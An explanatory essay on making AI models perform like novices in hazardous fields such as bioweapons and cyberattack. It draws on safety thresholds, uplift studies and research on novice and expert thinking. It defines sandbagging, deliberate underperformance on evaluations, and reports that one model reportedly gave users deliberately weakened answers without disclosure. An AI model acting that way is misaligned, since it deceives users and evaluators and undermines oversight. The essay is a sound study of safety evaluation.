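# What it means to make an AI model perform like a novice in a hazardous domain

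## What is a novice-level model, and why would anyone want one?

A novice-level model is an AI model that performs in one chosen field about as well as a person with little training in it, however skilled it is elsewhere. For example, a language model might write professional software and discuss a difficult diagnosis with a hospital doctor on equal terms, but do only about as well as a first-year biology student on biological weapons. It can explain what a virus is and why vaccines work, which any introductory textbook covers. On more advanced questions, its answers are vague or wrong, and rewording the question does not help because the model is unable to give a better answer.

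Hazardous domains are fields in which skilled help could enable mass harm. The main ones are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and attacks on computer systems. An expert has long training and practice in a domain, and a novice has little, though sources differ considerably on how little.

### Why developers worry about novices

The companies that build the largest models publish safety frameworks that name the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take once a model reaches a given level of ability, called a threshold. For weapons, developers define these thresholds by the help a model could give to people who are not experts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the lower of its two chemical and biological thresholds at models that could significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM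 degrees)" to make and use weapons of a known kind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026, defines a similar "High" threshold as meaningful help to a "novice", anyone with a basic relevant technical background, beyond what that person could do with the tools of 2021. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) gives Amazon's threshold as expert-level instruction that would enable a "non-expert" to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Amazon's threshold for computer attacks also refers to non-experts.

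These thresholds rest on a comparison between a person who has the model and a similar person who has only other resources. The difference in how well they do is uplift. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) explained OpenAI's phrase "novice uplift" to general readers as letting people without a background in biology do potentially dangerous things. (The framework's own novice starts slightly further on, with a basic technical background.)

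Researchers can measure uplift, at least on tasks that need no lab work. Scale Labs, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers, found that non-experts with AI help consistently beat a group that had only internet search, and beat trained experts on several benchmarks. Participants did all the tasks on a computer. Nemesys Insights ran a study for Amazon with nearly 800 participants. Krishna and colleagues report that the model fell below the CBRN threshold overall but gave meaningful uplift in the radiological domain, and that Amazon added further filters in response.

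Experts could misuse a model too, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives a reason to focus on novices. It argues that a person's prior knowledge determines how much AI must make up for, and so how far a new model changes what that person can achieve. A trained virologist might gain a collaborator, while a beginner might gain some of the training they never had. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black repeat a biosecurity slogan for this distinction: language models "raise the floor" for novices, while specialised biological AI models "raise the ceiling" for experts.

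Current models have reached the lower threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. It reported the same finding in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. In both cases, it judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon, and it released the models with safeguards. The models still contain the knowledge, so it is mostly these safeguards that keep expert help from novices today. These judgements are also uncertain. In a June 2025 post on biology, OpenAI conceded that its own assessments rest on assumptions that are hard to test and cannot definitively predict misuse.

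### From a novice user to a novice model

The novice in these thresholds is the user. The argument for a novice-level model is that a model that knows no more about a field than the person asking has little to teach them, and may well help them less than a library would. Keeping the model at a beginner's level in a hazardous field should therefore reduce the uplift for beginners towards zero, while programmers and doctors still get the expert help they pay for.

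That argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the model's other skills don't help in the hazardous domain. Righetti and colleagues argue that coding agents, which write and run software on their own, could help people modify or build harmful biological AI tools. So a model with a beginner's knowledge of biology and an expert's programming skill might be more dangerous than a biology exam would suggest.

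The argument also fits some thresholds better than others. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity doesn't mention novices and depends little on the user's training. It concerns models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them. By August 2026 OpenAI could no longer rule out cyber capabilities at its next level, "Critical", which the framework describes largely in terms of what a model can do on its own. A model with only a beginner's skill at computer attack would presumably stay below both levels because it is a poor attacker, regardless of its value as a teacher.

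A novice-level model, by contrast, would fall below Anthropic's upper biological threshold, which concerns a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists (the policy suggests hundreds). A model could know far more than any first-year student and still be unable to replace one of those specialists.

The main reason to keep a model at novice level, rather than remove the field altogether, is that the basics of a hazardous subject are also the basics of medicine or network administration. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes the developer's problem as an all-or-nothing choice: release a model that can be used for good or harm and accept the risk of misuse, or withhold it and lose the benefits. Filters around the model make the choice less stark, but they can block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable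 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), on the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, warned that the safeguards would sometimes do this, though they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A model that kept its elementary biology could, in principle, still answer a student who asks how vaccines work.

### A ceiling, a simulated beginner or a low score

"Perform like a novice" can mean quite different things. The meaning that matters for misuse, and the one used here, is a ceiling on the best a released model can do in the domain, no matter who is using it or how hard they try. A chess program with a novice ceiling would play like a beginner in every position, even if it had an hour to think and a grandmaster wrote its instructions.

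Researchers and teachers also want models that behave like learners, so that they can study learning or practise teaching. *LittleLearner* (2026) is a harmless example, a model with five billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) whose developers trained it from scratch on material at the level of American primary school, from kindergarten to fifth grade. To check that its exposure was limited, they tested it on passages that expert teachers had rated for difficulty. The model predicted the text less well as the passages got harder, while a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data predicted hard passages nearly as well as easy ones. This is good evidence that the model is unfamiliar with advanced text, but the test did not measure whether it makes the mistakes a child would.

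*LittleLearner* lacks the later material. Other simulated beginners are capable models that imitate novices but retain their full knowledge. That may be fine in a classroom, but it would be of very little use as a limit on what a model can do if the model could stop imitating a novice.

The loosest use of "novice level" is for a low test score, which can be misleading, as figures from Krishna and colleagues show. Their model, Nova 2.0 Lite, scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on the same test, even though 29% would be a fail in most schools. The model also scored about 82% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge. Neither percentage is a useful measure of the model's level without scores from people of known training on the same test.

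Simulated beginners and test scores still provide evidence about ceilings, though neither establishes one without further argument. For example, *LittleLearner* bears on whether a model can lack advanced knowledge, and scores from both people and models can show roughly where a model stands.

### Terms for what a model can do and what it does

A model's capability is what it can do with clear instructions and time to work, as opposed to what it usually does. A model that can solve quadratic equations under those conditions has that capability even if it often gets them wrong. Elicitation means bringing out a given level of performance through instructions, tools or training. Safety evaluators generally want the highest level they can get. In a January 2024 biology trial, OpenAI trained participants to get the model's best performance so that they could use the abilities it had.

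In this example, uplift would be the number of extra equations that pupils solve with the model. If they solve twelve out of twenty, and a similar class with a textbook and the web solves nine, the uplift is three equations.

A model refuses when it openly declines to do the homework. It sandbags when it can solve the equations but deliberately gets them wrong on an evaluation. OpenAI defines sandbagging more broadly, as an ability and propensity to respond to evaluations in a way that significantly diverges from performance under real conditions. Sandbagging is harder to detect than refusal because a sandbagged answer looks just like ignorance.

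Two further terms describe attempts to make a model actually lack the knowledge. In data filtering, developers remove algebra from the training text before training the model. In unlearning, they change a model that has already learned algebra so that it no longer shows the knowledge. This change may not be permanent. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* cites findings that a little further training can rapidly restore the knowledge.

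### Has any developer made novice level a goal?

No developer appears to have publicly set novice-level performance in a hazardous domain as a training target. OpenAI has used similar language, describing how it trains its models to give the general public high-level insight while withholding detail that a novice could misuse. But the novice in that description is the user, and the model retains the knowledge it withholds.

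The closest practice is probably Anthropic's experiment with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities more than its other capabilities during training, which the company mentioned when it released the model in April 2026. The announcement compared the result with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, but not with a person who had a particular amount of training. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training from the later Claude Opus 5 and that the model's cyber performance still rose.

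More often the developer leaves the model as it is and restricts who can use which abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos. With Claude Fable 5, the system passed requests on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's next most capable at the time and well above novice level. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. Anthropic apologised for this within days, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced.

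Some published research limits hazardous knowledge inside the model itself. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a way to get several capability profiles from one training run, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into parts of the model that developers can remove. In one model, Qwen3.5, the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, while the score on a test of general knowledge fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Blind guessing on the biology test would give about 25%. The aim is to make the hazardous-knowledge score as low as possible without much damage to other abilities, rather than to match a first-year student.

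A developer who wanted to match that student would have to specify the level, and existing thresholds are little help. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's biological threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The developer would need to decide which novice the model should match, on which questions, and how often it may do better. They would then have to get the model to perform at that level while keeping it expert in neighboring subjects. Someone would also have to check the result, which is hard because the same poor answers could come from ignorance, weak elicitation or sandbagging.

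## How do novices and experts differ in what they know and how they see a problem?

A developer who wanted a model to match a first-year student would first need to know how the student differs from an expert. The student knows less, but psychologists who compared beginners with experts in physics, chess and history found that the two groups also notice different things in the same problem. A test of knowledge can easily miss this difference.

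### Sorting physics problems

The best-known evidence comes from a sorting task. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) took 24 problems from a sequence of textbook chapters on mechanics, the physics of motion and forces. They asked eight advanced doctoral students (the experts) and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics (the novices) to sort the problems, each typed on a card, by how they would solve them. Participants had no pencil and paper, so they couldn't work out the answers first. "Novice" here means someone with a few months of teaching rather than none.

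The two groups looked alike on crude measures. Experts made 8.4 piles on average and novices 8.6, and the four largest piles held most of the cards in both groups (80% for experts, 74% for novices). When everyone sorted the cards again, the second sort matched the first very closely, so the novices weren't guessing. But the experts took longer over the first sort (18 minutes against 12), which is surprising if you think of experts as doing the same thing as beginners, only faster.

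Novices and experts put very different problems together in their piles. All eight novices grouped two problems about rotating discs, and seven grouped two about blocks on inclined planes (ramps). Six of the eight experts paired two problems that looked little alike, because conservation of energy solves both. Half the novices but no experts had a pile for inclined planes, while six experts but no novices had one for Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration).

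The novices used what Chi and colleagues called surface structure, meaning the objects in a problem, the physics words in its text, and the way the objects are arranged. The experts used deep structure, the physical law that solves the problem. *Categorization of problems to assess and improve proficiency as teachers and learners* (Singh, 2009) gives the example of a spinning skater and a collapsing neutron star, which look like problems from different subjects but are both covered by conservation of angular momentum. A student who learned the law from the skater may not see that it applies to the star. The search for deep structure may also explain why the experts were slower, since they had to analyze each problem further before they could categorize it.

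In a textbook, the objects and the laws often go together, so someone who puts the spring problems in one pile might be sorting by energy. For their second study, Chi and colleagues therefore put together 20 problems in which the same objects appeared with different laws. Two of the problems differed only in the question at the end. They reported how only one person at each level sorted the problems, so the results are vivid but closer to a set of case studies than to an experiment.

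When sorting the physics problems, the novice grouped four together because there was "always a block of some mass hanging down", though two called for forces and two for energy. He also made a pile called "conservation of energy", which sounds like an expert's category. However, the researchers had deliberately worded the two problems in it in terms of energy, when the main law in each was conservation of momentum. A physics professor disagreed with the researchers' classification on only one problem, but had already spent a good deal of time on the same problems for another task.

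A fourth-year physics student, whom the researchers called an advanced novice, sorted the problems by law and then divided them by object. Where the professor had one large pile for Newton's second law, the student had separate piles for force problems with springs, with pulleys and with inclined planes. He also kept the spring problems he thought were about energy apart from those he thought were about force, and he assigned quite a few problems to the wrong law. One student can't show how people in general develop, but it would be hard to describe his way of sorting as a percentage of an expert's.

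### What a novice knows about inclined planes

To check whether the novices simply hadn't learned much, Chi and colleagues gave two experts and two novices three minutes to say everything they could about problems of a given type. One novice had plenty to say about inclined planes. He described the angle of the plane, the mass and height of the block, the friction between them and the forces that might act on the block, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. One of the experts began with Newton's laws and conservation of energy, said when each applies, and then covered much the same physical details as the novice.

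The researchers rewrote these answers as rules of the form "if this is so, then do that". The experts' rules ended in methods, such as using conservation of energy if the plane is smooth. The novices' rules tended to end in a search for some quantity, such as the mass of the block. Several of one novice's rules had no "then" part. For instance, he raised the possibility that the block was at rest but didn't say what would follow. He seemed to know which details mattered but not what to do with them.

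The same gap appeared when people read a problem aloud and described how they would approach it. In one problem a block of mass M falls from a height X, and the solver has to consider how far it compresses a spring. An expert thought of energy almost as soon as she had read the opening phrase, and ended by equating the energy at the top with the energy stored in the spring. If X is the height above the spring, d the greatest compression, k the stiffness of the spring and g the acceleration due to gravity, her approach gives

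Mg(X + d) = ½kd².

A novice who read the same problem thought of F = Mg for gravity, because the block falls, and F = −kx, because it lands on a spring. Both formulas contained F, so he set them equal. Ignoring the sign, that gives a compression of Mg/k, which is where the block would rest if someone lowered it gently onto the spring. This answer doesn't include the height of the fall, so it is the same for a drop of one centimetre and a drop of ten metres. Each formula is correct, but he made the mistake of choosing them based on the objects in the problem.

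In a separate task, eight novices and eight experts, who were graduate students, circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was. The experts nearly always circled a subset of the words the novices circled, but they inferred things from those words that the text didn't state, such as that no outside force was acting. Chi and colleagues attributed this to tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put into words.

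### Chess positions and chunking

Chess gives a cleaner test, because researchers can make a position meaningless while keeping the same pieces. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a board to a master, a good club-level player (Class A) and a beginner for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. On positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the Class A player eight and the beginner four.

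The researchers then scattered the same pieces at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000), a review of research on learning, gives each player's score on the random boards as two or three pieces. So the master had a better memory only for chess positions that made sense.

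The usual explanation is chunking. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, but an item can be a group of things they have learned to recognise as one. A beginner sees a castled king, the rook beside it and the three pawns in front as five separate pieces, while a master sees a single familiar pattern and can recall all five pieces by remembering it. A random board has few familiar patterns, so the master has to remember pieces one at a time like everyone else.

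Chase and Simon found evidence for this in the players' pauses. Players put down a few pieces in quick succession, paused for more than two seconds, and then put down a few more. Pieces within a burst usually had some chess relation to each other, such as one defending the other, while pieces on either side of a pause were related about as often as expected by chance. The master's first burst on middle-game positions averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three types, all very common in real games.

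The master recalled larger chunks than the beginner and also more of them, 7.7 per position against 5.3. If chunking fully explained the master's advantage, all three players should have recalled about the same number. Chase and Simon suggested that he might organise chunks into larger groups or infer where some pieces ought to be, but they couldn't say which.

The claim about random boards also needed correcting. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 comparisons in which players saw a random board for ten seconds or less. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them, and the exception was Chase and Simon's own study. The advantage is small. A player rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, which ranks chess players by strength, recalls about one more piece from a random board and about five more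 from a real one. Chunking can explain this too, because someone who knows many patterns will find a few in a random position by chance.

The chess results are fairly encouraging for anyone who wants a model that is a beginner in only one subject. The National Research Council describes a comparison in which ten- and eleven-year-olds who played chess remembered more chess pieces than college students who did not play, although the students remembered more digits. This suggests that people's expertise can be confined to a narrow area. But chess is unusually separate from the rest of life, so the results are weak evidence about subjects that share their basic ideas with many others, as biology does with medicine.

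### Historians who did not know the facts

In both physics and chess, the experts also knew more, so it's hard to separate how much they knew from how they used it. These are easier to separate in history, because a historian of one period can know little about another. In *Historical Problem Solving*, Wineburg (1991) asked eight historians and eight high-school seniors to think aloud while examining documents and pictures about the Battle of Lexington, the opening fight of the American Revolution. Four of the historians specialised in American history, and the other four worked on subjects such as medieval Judaism and the history of Asia.

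The students were novices only in a relative sense. They had taken four years of history, their teachers had recommended them, and they had scored well on test questions that most of their age group got wrong. Wineburg reported in an account for the American Historical Association (1992) that the four historians from other fields averaged 35% on a short quiz about the Revolution drawn from a school textbook. According to the National Research Council, several students outscored several historians on facts.

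The result was the opposite when Wineburg asked everyone to rank the documents by how far a historian could trust them. The historians' rankings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.65 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), while the students' average was 0.14. All eight historians gave first or second place to the diary of a British officer who admitted losing control of his men. No student ranked it that high. The historians put an extract from a school textbook last, below a passage from a novel, while three students put the textbook at or near the top.

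The most telling case is the medievalist in *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (Wineburg, 1991), who answered only a third of the quiz questions (below 20% in the later account) yet read the documents much as the American specialists did. He noticed that the textbook made the colonists sound heroic and put quotation marks around "rebels", but the strongest student thought the same passage was "just reporting the facts". The student knew a lot about the Declaration of Independence, and this misled him. Because the colonists declared independence a year later, he assumed that they had wanted it all along, and he read an earlier letter professing loyalty to the king as a pretence.

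Sixteen people is a small sample, and the groups differed in more than their training in history. The historians were older and had spent years at university, which might have made them more sceptical readers of anything. Even so, the quiz alone would have ranked the medievalist below some of the students and been a poor guide to which of them could work out what happened at Lexington. A test of facts can miss the difference between a novice and an expert, or even rank them in the wrong order.

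This matters for a novice ceiling because facts are often the easiest part of expertise to supply. Wineburg gave everyone the documents, and the medievalist needed little more than that. A model that had lost the facts of a subject but kept an expert's way of working might likewise need little more than a textbook or a web search to perform like an expert. This is an analogy, since none of these studies tested a model, but it's a reason to be wary of taking a low score on a multiple-choice test as evidence that a model will perform like a novice.

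### Does the physics result hold up?

Psychologists now routinely describe expertise using the contrast between surface and deep structure, which rests largely on data from eight undergraduates. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh (2011) repeated the sorting task with three whole introductory classes of more than a hundred students each, and compared them with graduate students and professors. They found a wide spread of ability in the classes, and a large overlap between the graduate students and the students in the calculus-based introductory course.

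A follow-up, *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* (Mason and Singh, 2013), compared its categories with the original ones. The figures below are the percentages of people who used each category at least once.

| Category | Novices, 1981 (8 people) | Experts, 1981 (8 people) | Students in the calculus-based course (180 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
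| Inclined planes | 50 | 0 | 18 |
| Pulleys | 37.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Springs | 75 | 25 | 30 |
| Newton's laws | 0 | 75 | 38 |
| Energy principles | 0 | 75 | 73 |
| Momentum principles | 25 | 75 | 64 |

On energy and momentum, the later students look much more like the 1981 experts than the 1981 novices. The comparison isn't exact, because only seven of the original 24 problems survive and the calculus-based class didn't sort any of them. A class with weaker mathematical preparation did sort them, and 31% of its students still used an energy category, compared with none of the 1981 novices.

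The reason the results differ so much is unclear. Mason and Singh suggest that the 1981 volunteers might not have been taking the course at the time and might have forgotten the material. That can't be the whole explanation, since Chi and colleagues say the volunteers had just completed a semester of mechanics. With only eight volunteers, the group may have been unrepresentative.

Mason and Singh also found that the professors led the graduate students by more than the graduate students led the calculus-based class. The people Chi and colleagues called experts may therefore have been somewhere in the middle. Mason and Singh argue for placing people along several dimensions, of which sorting problems is only one, rather than dividing them into novices and experts.

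Sorting can also understate what a student knows. One introductory student told Mason and Singh that he preferred "friction" as a category because "force" was too vague and Newton's laws covered so many problems. A sort is evidence of what people think is worth grouping together, which is related to but different from what they can solve.

Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989) had already found a less sharp line between the groups. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, they asked people to judge whether two problems would have similar solutions. Experts relied mostly on deep structure, but surface similarity clearly made their judgements worse. Novices relied mostly on surface features, though they could use the underlying principles under certain conditions. So neither a mistake caused by surface similarity nor a correctly named principle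 is enough to tell whether someone is a novice or an expert.

Hardiman and colleagues then compared novices who had the same amount of experience but reasoned differently. Those who relied more on principles sorted problems more like experts and scored higher at solving them. This is probably the best reason to keep the distinction between surface and deep structure, because it correlates with performance in physics even among people with equal training.

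Novices and experts therefore differ by degree. Professors rely on principles more than graduate students do, and graduate students more than beginners. Some beginners see more in a problem than its ramps and pulleys, and a course title doesn't tell you how a student thinks. In Mason and Singh's classes, calculus-based students put 34% of the problems into categories that the researchers rated as good, compared with 19% for students on an algebra-based course with nearly the same content, so "as good as a first-year student" could mean either level.

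Mason and Singh chose not to repeat the second study, which crossed objects with laws, because the professors they consulted could not agree that the most elegant solution to a problem should count as the only expert one. However, they describe work by Veldhuis that gives some support for the intermediate student. Veldhuis studied a larger sample of novices and found that advanced novices tend to sort problems by both deep and surface structure.

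### Why a novice is not an expert with gaps

Suppose someone could delete a random half of the facts a physicist knows. The physicist would then do badly on a physics exam, and might well score the same as a first-year student. But the physicist would still have a different kind of mind from the student's, for several reasons.

The damaged physicist and the novice would fail on different problems. The physicist's gaps are random, so he would fail on any problem that required a missing fact, whether it involved ramps or neutron stars. The novice in the second physics study went wrong where the wording or the objects pointed to the wrong law, and would presumably have done much better where they pointed to the right one. The repeated sorts showed that novices are also consistent, which makes their errors look more like the product of a simpler method than like noise. In principle, a test could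 look for that pattern of errors as well as for a low score.

The physicist could also recover some of the lost knowledge. The National Research Council reports that when physics experts recall one equation, related ones follow quickly, while novices retrieve equations at more even intervals, as if searching a list. These connections let an expert derive a forgotten equation from related ones. A physicist who has forgotten the formula for the speed of a falling object can derive it from conservation of energy, since mgh = ½mv² gives v = √(2gh). A student who learned the formula as a separate fact has to look it up.

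Novices also hold beliefs that experts lack. The student who read independence back into 1775 was applying a belief about how history works, and removing knowledge from a historian would not produce that belief. The same is true of the conviction that problems with springs belong together. To turn an expert into a novice, you would have to add ideas as well as remove them.

Experts find it hard to judge how differently a novice would see a problem. Singh asked 21 graduate students, most of whom had been teaching introductory physics that term, to sort mechanics problems as a typical beginner would. Many objected that the task was pointless or "impossible". When they did try, they produced worse categories than their own, so they knew that beginners would sort less well. But they misjudged how often beginners would use particular categories.

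Methods for removing knowledge from a model don't delete facts at random either, and a model may not organise physics or biology as a person does. But the human evidence still affects how to interpret the results of these methods. Qwen3.5 scored low on hazardous biology after researchers removed knowledge from it. That score is equally compatible with a model that approaches biology as a beginner does and with one that, like Wineburg's medievalist, lacks facts but can still reason like a specialist about any document it is given.

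## What can experts do that novices cannot learn from text?

Wineburg's medievalist read documents like a specialist as soon as someone handed them to him, so text can evidently fill large gaps in what a person knows. It fills other gaps badly, because people need practice to turn a stated rule into a skill, and because some of what experts know is never written down. Someone who has only read books about tennis still can't serve, and most drivers couldn't describe how they judge when there is enough room to pull into traffic.

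### From a stated rule to a skill

In 1982, the psychologist John Anderson gave an influential account of how rules become skills. A learner starts with declarative knowledge, which is facts and instructions they can recite. Suppose a pupil has just learned to solve equations by doing the same thing to both sides. To solve 3x + 5 = 20, she recalls the rule, works out that she can subtract 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15, then recalls the rule again and divides by 3. This is slow, and she easily loses her place because she has to keep both the rule and the equation in mind.

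Anderson argued that, with practice, the mind compiles such knowledge into if-then procedures like the physics experts' rules. The pupil acquires specific procedures, such as subtracting any number that is added to the x term, and no longer has to recall the general rule. She also merges steps that always follow one another, going straight from 3x + 5 = 20 to x = (20 − 5)/3. Further practice strengthens the procedures that work and limits when she applies the ones that lead to errors.

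Anderson's account would explain why several of one physics novice's rules had no "then" part, because he had not yet practised enough to connect the facts to actions. It would also explain why experts often describe their own skills poorly, since they stopped using the stated rule long ago. But the account doesn't cover skills that don't start as stated rules. Children, for example, speak grammatically before anyone tells them a rule of grammar.

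Watching an expert helps less than you might expect. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) describes a hypothetical trainee who sees a warning light flashing, a dial switched off and a tone sounding. The expert arrives, checks the power supply, swaps a board and resets a gauge. The trainee might conclude that each sign calls for its own action, but the expert may have been responding to the combination, or may have recognised a type of fault that usually produces all three. All three explanations fit what the trainee saw, but they imply different actions when only two of the signs appear.

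Experts can think aloud, which shows learners more of their reasoning. The National Research Council describes a mathematics teacher, Schoenfeld, looking for a relationship between the roots of two polynomials that have the same coefficients in reverse order. His strategy was to try simpler cases. The equation ax + b = 0 has the root −b/a, and the reversed equation bx + a = 0 has the root −a/b, so each root is the reciprocal of the other. Students can copy this strategy. But before he reached the linear case, Schoenfeld had worked out the roots of a quadratic and dropped them because he saw nothing in them that would generalise. He didn't explain how he knew, and students who can't already recognise a promising pattern cannot copy that judgement.

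### Are there stages between novice and expert?

In the 1980s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, divided the progress from novice to expert into five stages. They often used driving as an example. A novice follows rules that ignore the situation, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also notices things that are hard to define, such as the sound of the engine. A competent driver chooses a goal and plans around it. A proficient driver sees at once what matters, for instance that the car is going too fast for a wet bend, but still has to decide what to do. An expert in the same situation slows down without having to think about it.

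In Anderson's view, an expert applies a large number of compiled rules very quickly. The Dreyfus brothers thought that an expert no longer follows rules at all, and they used this to argue that the rule-based AI programs of their time would never become experts.

The main objection to the five stages is that there is little evidence that they are separate. Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy made this criticism in 2009, and added that experts rely on slow, deliberate thinking more than the theory allows. Chess masters, for example, calculate lines of moves as well as recognising positions. The physics experts in the sorting study also took longer than the novices over their first sort, which would be surprising if experts simply saw the answer. A person can also be at different levels in different parts of one activity. A driver might be excellent on motorways but very bad at parking.

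So the stages are useful mainly for describing how people tend to rely less on explicit rules and more on what they notice as they practice. They are much less useful as a scale, because there is no agreed set of things that a person at "stage one" can and can't do.

### The lasers that would not lase

The sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge, the unspoken know-how that comes with practice, by following attempts to build a laser. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, and groups elsewhere tried to build their own. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins chose this case partly because success was easy to recognise. The equipment was fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built a simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

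The journals contained good information on how to build the laser, but Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that nobody got it to work without spending time in a laboratory that already had a working one. People who worked from articles alone ended up with something that looked like a laser but "wouldn't lase".

One problem was the length of the lead, the wire that carries charge from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode. The laser needs a pulse of electricity too short for an arc, a kind of continuous spark, to form in the gas. Every lead has some inductance, L, which limits how fast the current can change. If the voltage across the lead is V, the current rises at a rate of V/L. A longer lead has a higher inductance, so the current rises more slowly.

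A circuit diagram shows that a lead joins the capacitor to the electrode, but not where to put the capacitor. Builders who had only the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. Builders who had visited a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built a frame too. They could do this without understanding why the capacitor's position mattered.

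*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how long a small sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Western groups could not reproduce them for about twenty years, until the summer of 1999. Part of the skill was supporting the crystal without absorbing its energy. Collins attributes the delay only partly to missing tacit knowledge.

The lesson of the laser fits in one sentence: keep the lead short. In a 2010 book, Collins called this kind of tacit knowledge "relational", meaning that people could state it but haven't, perhaps because they don't realise that it matters. He distinguished it from two other kinds. "Somatic" tacit knowledge depends on the body. A physicist can write down how a bicycle stays upright, but reading the equations won't keep you from falling off. "Collective" tacit knowledge is an understanding of how other people do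 things, such as what drivers in a particular city expect of a cyclist. As Taber explains in a review of the book, Collins locates this knowledge in society rather than in any one person's brain.

Even algebra has a tacit part. Collins points out that students can learn the rule "change side, change sign" in a particular week, but not how to use symbols. They have to know that x means the same thing in chalk as in ink, and that it may stand for a different number in the next equation. Nobody could list all such rules, and even a very long list wouldn't tell a beginner how to use x in a new case.

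### Does tacit knowledge limit weapons programmes?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, examined past state and terrorist programmes in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012). She concluded that having the relevant information and expertise did not guarantee success, and that the way a programme organised and managed its people also mattered. This is particularly difficult for secret programmes, because secrecy keeps people from sharing what they know.

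*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* extends her argument to AI. In the Soviet programme, one factory received extensive written protocols from the institute that had designed a weapon. Production still took five years and required the designers to work at the factory alongside its staff. AI-generated instructions are also just text, so she expects them to have the same limits. Beginners couldn't tell when the instructions were wrong, and even correct instructions would need adapting to local conditions.

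Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thinks that analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of tips that someone could write down. Some tacit knowledge is personal and partly unconscious, and some exists only in a team whose members have worked together and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Even if a chatbot supplied every tip, a user working alone would still lack the knowledge that exists only in a team.

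Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that relying on the tacit-knowledge barrier may create a false sense of security. They point to an extremist who successfully carried out complex chemistry, and they argue that language models can put into words much of what makes technical projects succeed. After long exchanges with three models from 2024, they concluded that such models could already guide motivated users. The Belfer Center also lists substituting for tacit knowledge among the ways that models could lower barriers for inexperienced people.

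Exchanges with a model are limited evidence, because nobody had to carry out the advice. The unsuccessful laser builders also had accurate written information. But a model, unlike a journal article, can answer questions. A builder whose laser didn't work could describe it to a model, or show it a photograph, and ask what to check. If the model had learned that the leads needed to be short, the builder might not need to visit another laboratory. AI therefore seems most likely to weaken the barrier for relational tacit knowledge. It's less clear how a model would supply a steady hand or an experienced team.

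An experiment in mathematics tutoring gives this some support. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations with pupils in the first to fifth grades, each ending in a mistake, such as saying that 6 × 9 + 2 is 99. The data included a novice tutor's reply to each mistake and what an expert teacher would have said instead. The researchers gave examples to a language model, GPT-4o, and had it write down the steps behind the experts' replies. They then gave these steps to people who had never tutored mathematics. Another group got guidance that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors, and a third got no guidance.

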